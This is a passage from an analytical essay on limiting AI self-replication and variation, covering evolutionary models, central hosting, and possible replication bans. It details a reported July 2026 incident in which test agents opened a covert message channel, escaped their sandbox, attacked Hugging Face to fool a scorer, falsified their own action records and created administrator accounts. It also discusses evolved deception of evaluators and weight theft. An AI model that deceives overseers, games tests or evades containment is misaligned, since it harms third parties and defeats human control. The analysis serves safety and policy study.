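An average R can also hide places where the limit hardly works. In *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, Alexander and Day (2010) extended this kind of model to contact networks and found that a pathogen's fitness depends on the population it circulates in. An AI variant that fails on 95% of servers could still spread among the other 5% if those servers mostly exchange software with one another.

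The model shows which changes to a limit matter most, but it can't show how long any particular limit would hold, because nobody has measured r, b or µ for AI systems.

### What each control has to know

To enforce a limit, someone has to establish whether a copy or a change was authorised. This is usually easier than judging whether a system's behaviour is harmful, which correction requires. A server can compute a file's checksum, compare it with a list of approved ones and refuse to run anything else, without anyone having to predict what the rejected file would do. Ofria's digital organisms got past his tests by behaving differently in them, but a checksum doesn't depend on how a file behaves.

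Müller and colleagues make a similar point about disease in their reply to Boudry. They write that before the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists knew all the conceivable routes by which new animal diseases could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. Regulators would not have needed to know which virus was coming. But governments did not close the routes even though scientists knew them, which shows how hard it can be to close a known route.

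Authorisation also requires someone to judge which models go on the list, and they will rely largely on behavioural tests. If the tests missed a fault, the server will run the faulty model. Prevention does reduce the number of judgements. Evaluators can spend months on one model before approving it, whereas inspectors of a varied population have to judge thousands of variants while they are running. But a mistake about the one approved model affects every copy.

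An authorisation check also fails on machines that don't run it. If someone steals a model's weights and copies them onto private hardware, the provider's list has no effect there. Investigators might still find those copies from their behaviour, such as attacks on other computers. So prevention works best where the enforcer controls the machines, and correction may be the only option for copies elsewhere.

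### How bodies combine the two

Animals face the problem of selection among their own cells. *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution* (Pepper, Sprouffske and Maley, 2007) cites estimates that a human body has about 100 trillion cells and that the small intestine alone sheds ten billion a day. The body has to replace the lost cells by cell division, and any division can produce a mutant that multiplies at the expense of other cells. Cancer results when such mutants take over.

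Part of the defence comes from how tissues are arranged. Nowak, Michor and Iwasa (2003), in *The linear process of somatic evolution*, modelled this with a line of cells. The line represents a colonic crypt, a tiny pit in the lining of the colon, with a stem cell at the bottom. According to *Patterns of Proliferative Activity in the Colonic Crypt Determine Crypt Stability*, one cell in the line divides at each step. One daughter keeps the old position and the other takes the position next to it. The cells beyond move along, and the crypt sheds the cell at the far end.

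A mutant cell halfway up the line can divide ten times as fast as its neighbours and still not take over, because its descendants never move down and divisions below push them towards the exit. Only a mutation in the stem cell can spread to the whole crypt. *Cancer Evolution*, a review of mathematical models, describes this as reducing the number of cells at risk from N, the length of the line, to one. The body doesn't have to detect the mutant, because cell division pushes it out along with its normal neighbours.

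Pepper and colleagues simulated a more realistic arrangement, in which stem cells renewed themselves and their other daughter cells passed through several stages of division until they could no longer divide. Mutants that arose outside the stem cells never took over, however fast they divided. Each added stage roughly halved the risk that the population would evolve to divide twice as fast. The exception was a tissue with only two stages, which did worse than one with none because its stem cells had to divide more often to supply the rest. The protection also weakened when cells in the middle stages could renew themselves. A mutation that disrupted the sequence of stages created a new self-renewing population, and selection resumed there.

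The AI equivalent would be to start every running copy from one master version and never let a copy alter the master. There could then be a very large number of copies, but only the master would have lasting descendants. A copy that managed to write its own changes into the master would correspond to Pepper's disrupting mutation.

The arrangement also keeps lineages short, so cells accumulate fewer mutations. *Hierarchical tissue organization as a general mechanism* analyses this benefit mathematically. A stem cell that produced 1,024 cells one at a time would have to divide 1,024 times. If it instead divides once and its daughter's line then doubles ten times, no cell is more than 11 divisions from the start.

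Bodies also correct harmful changes after they occur. Cells repair damaged DNA, and the gene TP53 triggers the death of heavily mutated cells. Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of Cancer*, adds that cells need regular signals from other cells that all is well, and self-destruct if the signals stop. This is a form of expiry, which any limit on copying needs, but cancer cells have escaped this safeguard. Nowak also notes that a relatively large share of the mutations possible in a precancerous cell make it multiply faster, because they break protective mechanisms. If the same holds for AI, a change could be much more likely to disable a safeguard than to add a new ability.

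Both defences have drawbacks, according to *Should tissue structure suppress or amplify selection to minimize cancer risk?* (Hindersin, Werner and colleagues, 2016). Mice with extra TP53 activity age early and live shorter lives on average. A structure that weakens selection protects bad mutants as well as fast ones. The table uses the paper's formulas to give the chance that, in a tissue of ten cells, a mutation in one randomly chosen cell spreads to all ten.

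| Mutant's rate of division, compared with normal cells | Chance if any cell can replace any other | Chance in a one-way line |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10% slower | 6% | 10% |
| The same | 10% | 10% |
| 10% faster | 15% | 10% |
| Twice | 50% | 10% |

The line makes a fast-dividing mutant much less likely to take over, but it makes a slow one a hundred times more likely to. Hindersin and colleagues conclude that weakening selection reduces the build-up of mutations only if more than roughly one in N mutations is advantageous, where N is the number of cells in the tissue. The proportion must be higher if the advantages are small. They also note that a single line has no spare, so the whole line dies if the stem cell does.

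It has been less certain whether the structure of real tissues weakens selection, because small changes in a model's layout can reverse the effect. Kuo, Nombela-Arrieta and Carja (2024) report in *A theory of evolutionary dynamics on any complex population structure* that the architecture of the stem cell's surroundings suppresses selection.

This comparison favours combining prevention with correction, but bodies meet only a modest standard. Pepper and colleagues expect imperfect separation of the cell types to postpone disease mostly to old age. That is good enough for evolution, since most animals have reproduced by then, but it would not be enough for a danger that people wanted to exclude permanently. A master version also has the weakness that Hindersin and colleagues describe, because a poor master stays in use if nothing competes with it.

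### When systems design their successors

All these models treat harmful changes as random and mostly small, but an AI that designs its own successor could make a large change on purpose. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with a tree of possible programs. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing various successors, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program. The tree is infinite, and even the number of programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

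In this model, people control which of a program's designs run, but not what it designs. They allocate computing power to each program's descendants, and Harris calls that amount the program's fitness. If they allocate none, the program leaves no descendants, however clever its designs are.

Harris proves that long-run success depends on the lineage exponent, the geometric average growth factor of a program's whole line of descent over many generations. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its successors have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its successors have a fitness of 1.2. After one generation A's line is ahead, by 2 to 1.2, so developers who test only the current version would expect it to stay ahead. After ten generations A's line is still at 2, while B's has grown to 6.2 and makes up three quarters of the population.

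Fitness doesn't have to rise over time in the model, and it can fall to zero if every program designs a worse successor. Harris then adds the condition that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever makes exact copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population converges on the highest fitness that any line can reach or approach. For example, if the highest fitness is 2 and a tenth of each program's offspring are locked, the locked copies of the best program double every generation. The unlocked population can grow by a factor of at most 1.8, because a tenth of its offspring are locked, so locked copies end up as almost the whole population.

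This result shows that partial limits on variation can strengthen selection. The locks preserve every successful version exactly, while other programs keep producing new versions that compete with it. Freezing systems would stop selection only if developers froze all the competing versions or stopped copying the successful ones more than the others.

Whether the outcome is good depends on what people reward. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of a program's real usefulness and its success at deceiving the evaluators. If programs can maximise both at once, the population evolves towards doing so. Deception can therefore evolve even while people fully control which programs run, much as wrong answers did in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market.

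Harris tentatively suggests that developers should base reproduction on objective tasks with a bounded score rather than on human opinion. Programs would then gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators. They could still exploit flaws in the tasks, as Harris acknowledges. GenProg's empty list, for example, passed a fully automatic test. Harris also warns that high average fitness isn't enough where a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, because a few bad programs might still appear.

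The model leaves out a great deal, including communication between programs, coalitions, merged code and reactions to what people do. Even so, it shows that a hundredfold cut in the number of copies may achieve little if one remaining system can deliberately design the dangerous change. A variant that needs five changes may then get them all in one generation. Control over computing power holds up better, because in the model it works whatever the programs design. But the model assumes this control holds, so it doesn't cover a program that could obtain computing power without permission.

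### Harm that needs no selection

Prevention can remove selection completely and still leave a dangerous system in place. If training gives a model a serious flaw, every copy of that model has it from the start. The copies don't vary, and the flaw doesn't have to help them spread.

Suppose that any newly trained model has a 5% chance of such a flaw. If a million users all rely on one model, there is a 5% chance that every copy is flawed. Engineers call a fault that appears in every copy a common-mode failure. If the users divide equally among 20 models with independent flaws, there is a 64% chance that at least one model is flawed, but each flawed model reaches only 50,000 users. The expected number of affected users is 50,000 in both cases, but relying on one model makes harm less likely and much larger when it happens. Separately trained models may also share flaws, in which case dividing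 the users would help less than this example suggests.

Uniform copies are easier to correct once someone has found the flaw, because the same repair works on all of them. But limits on copying and variation don't help anyone find the flaw, which is the difficult part.

A flaw produced by training can also undermine the limits themselves. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives a system leverage over people, especially if the system can act on its own, whether the deception arose from evolution or, as Boudry thinks, from training. They add that the system could use this leverage to gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. If the deception came from training, selection would begin only after the limits had failed, and would have had no part in producing the flaw that caused the failure.

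## What would hosting a few models centrally prevent, and how could it break?

Central hosting keeps a model on machines where its provider can limit copying and variation. Most chatbot users already rely on central hosting through a website or app.

### How a host controls copying

The weights of a hosted model are files in the provider's storage. The provider's software loads them into the memory of a group of specialised chips, which creates one instance. A user's request goes over the internet to an instance, which sends back an answer. The software starts more instances when requests pile up and stops some when demand falls.

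The provider can withdraw access in one step. If it cancels a customer's account, that customer's next request fails. If it stops every instance of a model, nobody can use the model unless someone else has the weights. The provider can also replace a model without users installing anything. Customers send their requests to a named service and the provider decides which weights answer them, so once it switches to a corrected version, every new request reaches that version.

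Under central hosting, a variant's growth factor depends on the hosting company's decisions. If the company runs 10,000 instances and 100 of them are a new version, that version makes up 1% of the population until the company changes the number. Outsiders can't keep an old version running after the company withdraws it, and they can fine-tune the model only if the company offers that service.

Customers influence these decisions, though. The software adds instances to meet demand, so if a version that flatters people attracts more requests, it will get more instances. The company then has a commercial reason to build its next version from that one. This is still a breeder scenario, but customers do much of the choosing. Rivals can also train their own models to imitate a hosted model's answers, which passes on some of its behaviour without copying its weights. And the prompts and memories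 that customers store can vary and spread while the weights stay the same.

A central host can run many copies of a few models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes experiments in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from several models.

### A reproduction centre for robots

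The closest worked-out proposal, in *Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021), concerns robots that reproduce and evolve in the physical world. Each robot has a digital specification that serves as its genes. Software alters one robot's specification or mixes those of two parents, and 3D printers and robot arms build the offspring. Eiben and colleagues worry that such robots could multiply until they exhausted local resources, as locusts do. They also worry that robots bred for a task could evolve harmful ways of doing it, such as dismantling houses for the stone.

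The main proposed remedy is to allow reproduction only in one or a few centres. The people running a centre would count the robots, limit how many it built per day and test new ones before releasing them. They could also examine a new specification and destroy it before anything was built from it. A "kill switch" would halt all reproduction.

A daily limit greatly slows growth. If 100 robots could each build one copy a day, and so could the copies, there would be about 102,000 robots after ten days. A centre that built at most 20 a day would add no more than 200 in that time. The limit works whatever traits evolve, as long as robots can't reproduce anywhere else. But it doesn't stop selection, because robots with some traits may still get more of the 20 places than others. Eiben and colleagues intend this, because they want useful robots to evolve. A host that wanted to prevent selection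 would have to restrict variation as well.

Eiben and colleagues list several ways in which evolving robots might escape these controls:

- They might find a way to reproduce outside the centre. The paper calls this very unlikely and suggests controlling the supply of some ingredient that every robot needs.
- They might stop sharing data about what they do, which the paper considers more realistic. A compulsory recorder in every robot, like an aircraft's black box, would partly solve this.
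- Robots designed not to want to reproduce independently might lose that trait over the generations, so the centre would have to check every new robot for it.
- People might become fond of robots that evolved big eyes or appealing sounds, and then give them extra energy, let them reproduce or refuse to use the kill switch.

Software can reproduce elsewhere much more easily than robots can, because copying a file doesn't take a factory. The specialised chips that the largest models need are the nearest thing to a controlled ingredient. Affection may make people reluctant to use a kill switch on AI too, but commercial dependence is probably a bigger obstacle, because a company whose customers rely on a model all day loses money and goodwill by stopping it.

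### How complete does the control have to be?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want central human control over AI reproduction to be, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "absolute and complete". Besides their argument about selection for escape, they reason that AI systems and people use the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

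Within the provider's own data centres, that demand is stricter than necessary, because repeated sweeps can hold a variant's growth factor below 1 even if each sweep misses some instances. The demand makes more sense for the weights, because a single copy outside the provider's control can be the source of any number of others, so one mistake in guarding the weights may be permanent.

### The July 2026 incident

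The most serious known failure of control over hosted AI began on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI described it in a technical report in August 2026, and METR published its investigation with Redwood Research the same day. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without direct internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software, and they also used it to reach the internet.

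METR found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the company's live systems and took credentials and private code.

Controlling where the models ran did not prevent this. The agents ran on OpenAI's servers throughout, but they acted on Hugging Face's servers. A host therefore has to limit both how many instances it runs and what they can reach.

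#### Harm without selection among agents

The attack didn't require Darwinian selection among the agents. OpenAI's staff decided how many to start, and neither report suggests that agents left more copies by joining in. Some agents ruined their own chance of completing a task to get information for the group. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish behaviour, so his theory would not lead us to look for such sacrifices.

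Harmful behaviour still passed from some agents to others, partly through training. OpenAI found that agents sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of a training task, which made them more likely to do so again. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, this behaviour became more common and serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply. The message channel was available while OpenAI trained that model. Every instance of the model would have started with whatever habits the finished weights contained.

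Agents also copied techniques from the messages. Some worked out how to falsify parts of the record of their own actions and shared the method, and METR found signs of its use in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Techniques that agents copy, change and pass on come close to meeting Lewontin's conditions. METR describes increasingly sophisticated versions, but the agents improved them deliberately over a few days, and nobody measured whether the better ones displaced the others. The incident is at most weak evidence of selection, and only among techniques rather than agents. Limiting the number of agents would not by itself have stopped a technique from spreading among those already running.

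#### How fast was the shutdown?

OpenAI controlled the hardware, the weights and the test, so it was very well placed to stop the agents. Its report gives the following sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team noticed an agent using the message channel, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Staff traced a security alert to the test, but advised that they did not need to stop it |
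| July 5–6 | After an outage, staff took the shared service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents reached the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | Another alert led staff to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, stopped the test and began containment |
| July 23 | Staff reported that they had shut down all work using the main model's family, and OpenAI had locked down the weights |
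| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family |

Containment began about a day after the alert on July 19, but recognising the problem took eight weeks from the first observation in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. The company says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise in early July that the message channel existed or how significant it was. The repairs of July 5 and 6 were a form of correction, but they changed the shared service, not the model's behaviour, and agents found another way through within two days.

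The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week when OpenAI began containment. According to METR, activity fell mainly because a large share of the agents, including every central coordinator it had identified, stopped running around the start of July 12. METR doesn't know why so many stopped at once. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13. The attack ended more because agents stopped running and Hugging Face defended itself than because OpenAI could switch the model off.

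The last version turned up ten days after the alert, which suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete, up-to-date list of where the model family was running. A count of every copy, like Eiben and colleagues' count of every robot built, would be useful here. The delay would have mattered much more if the agents had been able to multiply freely, since a program whose copies doubled every day would have multiplied about a thousandfold in that time.

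But OpenAI's control over what ran on its servers was also weakening. By July 19, agents had gained administrator control over part of its cloud system and started software there themselves. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A host's power to start and stop instances depends on the security of the system it uses to do so. An agent that took over that system could authorise its own copies.

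OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning more widely. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying flag, and it expects teams to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes. It is also building tools to stop whole categories of tests at once. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company made this judgement in hindsight, about a kind of incident it had already studied.

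### One fault in every copy

The most obvious danger of hosting only a few models is common-mode failure, where many agents fail in the same way at once. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message channel for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% quickly joined in. Human attackers would rarely agree so readily. The agents may have done so because they came from a small number of models with similar training, but they also persuaded one another, and we can't separate the two causes using METR's figures.

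The fault also depended on circumstances. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the channel. A fault shared by every copy can stay hidden until many copies meet the same unusual conditions, and then appear in hundreds of them within days.

Using more than one model gave little protection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took part alongside the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. On July 19, agents running on another unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator access. All of these models came from one developer and ran on connected systems.

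A host can at least apply the same remedy to every copy. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that models could become over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with the standing instructions and software used in its products. The research agents had run without them. The same weights can therefore be much safer in one setting than in another, and a central host controls the setting. But a change to the instructions that made the models less safe would reach every user as quickly as a remedy would.

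Shared faults also weaken checks in which one model reviews another's work. Suppose a model misses 5% of dangerous actions. If a second model also misses 5%, and its errors are independent, the two together miss 0.25%. If the second is a copy that makes the same mistakes, they still miss 5%. If the second misses half of what the first misses, they miss 2.5%, so the extra check removes half the failures instead of the 95% it would remove if the errors were independent.

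#### What research on monoculture adds

Economists and computer scientists call heavy reliance on one decision-making system algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop. Suppose ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a certain applicant. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the applicant is about one in ten million. If they all use the same model in the same way, the chance is 20%.

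Sharing a model can also make decisions worse overall, even when it is the best judge available. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analyse this problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. To take an invented example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is excellent. An algorithm ranks that applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. If both firms follow it, they hire its top two choices, so one of them gets the excellent applicant 80% of the time.

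Now suppose that the firms use their own judgement, which is slightly less accurate. The first firm picks the excellent applicant 55% of the time. When it fails, the second firm takes a fresh look at the two who remain and picks correctly 65% of the time. The chance that one of them hires the excellent applicant is now

0.55 + 0.45 × 0.65 = 0.84

The firms do better together with the less accurate method, because the second firm doesn't repeat the first one's mistake.

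Such losses may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss of total welfare in a model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. It leaves open whether the same holds in other models of monoculture. This is a good reason not to assume that every shared AI model does serious economic damage. The result has little bearing on rare catastrophic faults, because a poor hiring decision does limited harm to one firm, whereas a security failure can spread from one company to others.

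### Theft, insiders and outages

Central hosting concentrates valuable model weights in a few places, which makes those places worth attacking. If a provider has a 1% chance each year of losing its weights to a thief, the chance of at least one theft over ten years is nearly 10%. The thief could be an outside hacker, an employee or, in principle, the model itself.

A large model's weights might take up a terabyte, which gives some protection against copying. If the provider limits unexplained outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, giving staff time to notice. During the July incident, agents downloaded a private dataset of 731 megabytes through an improvised route into OpenAI's systems, and a terabyte is almost 1,400 times as much. But a traffic limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage device, and after the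 July incident it would be unwise to assume that staff always notice unusual traffic within 11 days.

An insider who can alter the weights, or the instructions that accompany every request, can change what all users receive without stealing anything. This is the drawback of being able to replace every copy at once. OpenAI describes agents that tried to exploit a similar weakness. They replaced a trusted package in the shared store with their own software, which any later test that requested the package could have run. OpenAI found no evidence that any test did. Providers can reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve each change and by having every server check the approved version's checksum, but the list of approved versions also needs protection.

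Outages are more common and less sinister. A service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year, and if everyone depends on it, they all lose access at the same time. If customers could switch between three equally reliable hosts that failed independently, they would have no working host for only a fraction of a second a year on average. Hosts that use the same cloud company or the same software don't fail independently. In early July, heavy activity by OpenAI's agents took down a shared service that many of the company's research projects used.

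Dependence also makes deliberate shutdown harder. If hospitals and payment systems ran on one model, stopping it could cause serious harm at once, while the danger of leaving it running might still be uncertain. Operators would have good reasons to wait for more evidence, and a fault could do more damage in the meantime. A plan to shut the model down is much more credible if users have an alternative.

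### Who controls the host?

Müller and colleagues ask for central human control but don't settle which humans should have it. A company that hosted most of the world's AI could decide whom to serve, what to charge and which requests to refuse. It could also change a model to favour its own interests, and users would have no earlier version to return to. A government that controlled the host could do the same and also outlaw alternatives. These dangers don't depend on any fault in the model, and better security could make them worse by strengthening the owner's control.

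The argument for central hosting is that it makes responsibility clearer. Eiben and colleagues draw on an account of human control which requires that people can trace a system's behaviour to at least one person who understands how the system works and why its behaviour matters morally. This is easier with one host than with thousands of anonymous operators. After the July incident, it was clear which company had to explain itself. But clear responsibility doesn't guarantee good decisions, as the June 27 advice to keep the test running shows.

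### Can a host make itself less fragile?

As a safeguard, providers commonly use a staged rollout, giving a new version to a small share of users first and expanding it if nothing goes wrong. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million fault, a full release led to about ten failures on the first day. If only 1% of requests go to the new version, the first failure occurs after ten days on average, and the provider can then withdraw the version. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure, however, the provider would have to keep the rollout at 1% for about 30 days.

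Staged rollouts work well for faults that show up in ordinary use and do limited damage. They work less well if the first failure is catastrophic or the fault needs conditions that the first users don't create. They would not have helped with the main model in the July incident, because OpenAI never intended to release it. A provider that wanted the same protection during development would have to start with a few agents on a restricted network and add more only after checking what the first ones did. OpenAI launched tens of thousands at once, which gave it much less opportunity to check.

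Using several independent hosts reduces the harm from any one fault, outage or abuse of power. The hosts would need separately trained models, separate security and different owners, because otherwise one failure could still affect them all. But more hosts also means more places from which weights could escape. With five hosts, each with its own model and a 1% annual chance of theft, the chance that at least one loses its weights within ten years is 39%, compared with nearly 10% for a single host. A few hosts therefore seem better than one if a shared fault is the greater worry, but one may be better if a single stolen model could cause a catastrophe. Nobody has good enough estimates of either risk to say what the best number is.

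A host controls most of the evidence about itself, a problem that outside audits address. For the METR investigation, three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps, which greatly improved the final report.

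The audit also had considerable limits. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves and had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It stands by its conclusions, but discloses that it considered how its report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators. An auditor with a legal right of access would not have to consider this.

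The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposed wider inquiry. Investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. That is too slow to stop an incident that unfolds over three days and can only improve the response to the next one, so the host still needs its own people watching the agents and willing to stop them.

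## Can self-replication be banned, and would a ban hold?

Boudry would ban only the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild, while his critics would ban self-replication altogether and have people control all AI reproduction. Under his rule, a company could still let an agent copy itself freely inside its own data centre, which the stricter rule would forbid. Both rules need a definition of what counts as an AI system copying itself, which is difficult to write.

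### Which copies would be illegal?

Software routinely copies programs. Phones back up their apps, installers write programs to new disks, and websites start more instances of a program when traffic rises. A law against programs that copy themselves would prohibit much of this copying. Self-replication is a narrower category than self-copying, because it excludes copies that a person has authorised.

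| What happens | Would a narrow ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| A system copies its weights to a new machine and starts them there | Yes, unless a person approved the copy |
| An agent starts sub-agents to help with a task | Only if it exceeds the limits its operator set |
| A program writes its own successor | Only if it also runs the successor without approval |
| A person copies a model | No |

A person must be able to approve copies in groups, because nobody could approve by hand every sub-agent that a coding agent starts. With a hosted model, a sub-agent is often another series of requests to weights that are already running. The operator can approve a class of copies in advance, stating the version, the total number, the machines and an end date. The total matters most, because if each agent may start three others, and those may do the same, ten rounds produce more than 88,000 agents without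 any agent breaking its own limit.

A program that writes its successor may be improving itself without replicating. If a person reviews the new version and decides to run it, the program has not replicated itself, though the new version may still be dangerous. An exact copy involves no improvement. But a replication ban must also cover modified copies, or a system could evade it by changing one number in its weights.

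A narrow ban would still let people copy AI systems, so a system could persuade or pay someone to make the copy. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft UK law from a campaigning non-profit, offers a useful test. It treats a system as using a capability independently if a person's involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", or if the person only provides access or resources at the system's direction. Under the same test, an engineer's approval would not count as authorisation if they clicked "approve" on every request without reading it.

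Courts can't punish a program, so the ban has to fall on people and companies. It could take one of three forms:

- A ban on conduct would make operators liable if their system made an unauthorised copy.
- A ban on design would forbid anyone to build or release a system intended to replicate itself.
- A ban on capability would forbid systems that are able to do it, whether or not they ever do.

Laws against hacking already cover much of the deliberate misconduct, since releasing a worm into other people's computers is a crime in most countries. They fit less well if an agent legally rents a server and copies itself there without anyone intending it. A ban on the act of self-replication would fill that gap but would apply only after the first copy existed. A ban on systems capable of self-replication would apply earlier, but it could also outlaw any good coding agent, because moving files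 and setting up servers are ordinary engineering tasks. The most workable rule is probably a ban on designing systems to replicate themselves, combined with a duty on operators to prevent unauthorised copies.

### From copying to a lineage

Rana and Singh want regulators to use a wider test, meant to detect whether a system could become a lineage. The test is based on five properties: replication, inheritance, variation, selection pressure and access to the outside world.

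Suppose a coding agent starts 20 helpers and deletes them and their notes an hour later. The agent can create instances and may have internet access, but nothing passes from these helpers to later ones. If the operator's software instead saves the most successful helper's notes and gives them to the next 20, the system also has inheritance, variation and selection, even though it makes no more copies than before and an operator approved every one. A replication ban would not apply to either version, but Rana and Singh's assessment would flag the second.

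Rana and Singh illustrate why this is urgent with Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory during one continuous run. The software can also update the underlying model without restarting the task. Existing rules mostly cover a model's abilities, intended use and security. Rana and Singh think these rules are necessary but would not show when a static system had turned into a population of lasting, modifiable agents.

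The assessment would determine which systems need controls. The controls are mostly yes-or-no conditions for release. A developer could not release an agent that acquires cloud computing autonomously or deploys itself unsupervised. The developer would have to run agents in a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what they can reach), log risky actions independently and sign each variant so that it could be revoked. The agents would also have to pass shutdown tests specified in advance, including in conditions unlike those they were trained in.

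These conditions are easier to audit than a general instruction to keep AI under control. But "unsupervised" still needs a definition, and a developer could meet every condition with a system that evolves quickly under supervision. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market would probably have met them all, since its agents neither bought computing power nor deployed themselves.

### Can today's systems replicate?

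The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on the component skills of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and keeping a copy running. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported that success rates on these tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. It added that the tasks were simplified and that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions.

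Component scores are hard to convert into a risk. Suppose replication takes four steps and a system has a 60% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, it completes all four 13% of the time. If it can try ten times without anyone noticing, its chance of at least one success is 75%. So the same score can mean a small or large risk, depending on how quickly people notice failed attempts.

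The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review backed by some 30 governments, similarly found in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. Both assessments came before agents took over part of OpenAI's cloud system in July 2026, so they are a poor guide to what systems could do by the end of that year. A ban would be easier to introduce before systems can replicate reliably, but regulators shouldn't count on having much time.

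### How a ban could work in practice

#### Signatures that expire

A digital signature lets a server check that a developer approved a particular version. The developer signs the file's checksum with a secret key, and any server can check the signature with the matching public key. The server then needs no list of approved checksums, and it refuses any altered file.

To revoke a version, the developer can publish a list of cancelled signatures or issue signatures that expire unless it renews them. Expiring signatures are safer, because a server that has lost contact with the list might keep running a cancelled version. With daily renewal, a version could run for at most 24 hours after the developer withdraws it, on any server that follows the rule. Expiring signatures also provide the time limit that a limit on copying needs.

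Agents are harder to sign than weights because their memories change with every task. A developer could sign the agent's template and delete the memory when the task ends. If the developer wanted later agents to inherit the memory, someone could inspect and sign it first. Inspection would slow down systems meant to learn continuously, and inspectors might not recognise a harmful instruction among thousands of harmless notes.

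#### Lineage records

A signature shows that someone approved a version, while a lineage record shows where the version came from. Rana and Singh want these records to cover everything from prompts to deployment settings, including reward models (systems that score another model's answers during training).

Suppose a developer has made 40 adapters for one model and 25 prompt variants for each adapter, giving 1,000 variants. If one adapter is faulty, the developer can use complete records to find the 25 variants that use it, revoke them and leave the other 975 running. Without records, it would have to test all 1,000 or shut them all down. Such records might also have helped OpenAI in July to find every version of the affected model family sooner.

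But agents could also tamper with the records, as some of OpenAI's agents apparently did in July, so Rana and Singh are right to want independent logging. The machine that keeps the log should let agents add new entries but not edit old ones.

#### Checks by cloud companies

An AI system needs a computer to run elsewhere, and a large model needs specialised chips. Cloud companies rent these out and could check who is renting them. ControlAI's draft would require designated suppliers of AI computing to keep a register of their customers, including how much computing each one receives and, as far as the supplier knows, what it is for. These suppliers would also send the government regular returns on their capacity and their largest customers. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that someone was using its computers for an offence under the proposed law.

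ControlAI designed these rules to stop superintelligence, but they would also help to enforce a replication ban. They wouldn't cover ordinary computers, which can run small models, because the draft defines computing power in terms of hardware designed or configured primarily to accelerate AI.

Sharing reports between cloud companies can greatly reduce an unauthorised system's chance of renting a server. Suppose each company rejects 95% of such attempts. If the system tries 50 companies and each decides independently, it has a 92% chance of finding one that accepts it. If the first rejection leads every company to refuse it, the chance stays at 5%. Sharing would also make mistakes worse, because a legitimate customer rejected in error by one company would be refused by all of them.

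#### No purchases without a responsible person

Many companies already let software rent more servers when demand rises, so a rule against autonomous purchases would need an exception for accounts with a named owner and a spending limit. With a limit of $1,000 and a price of $2 per chip-hour, an agent could buy at most 500 chip-hours. A copy of the model that needs eight chips could run on that for about two and a half days.

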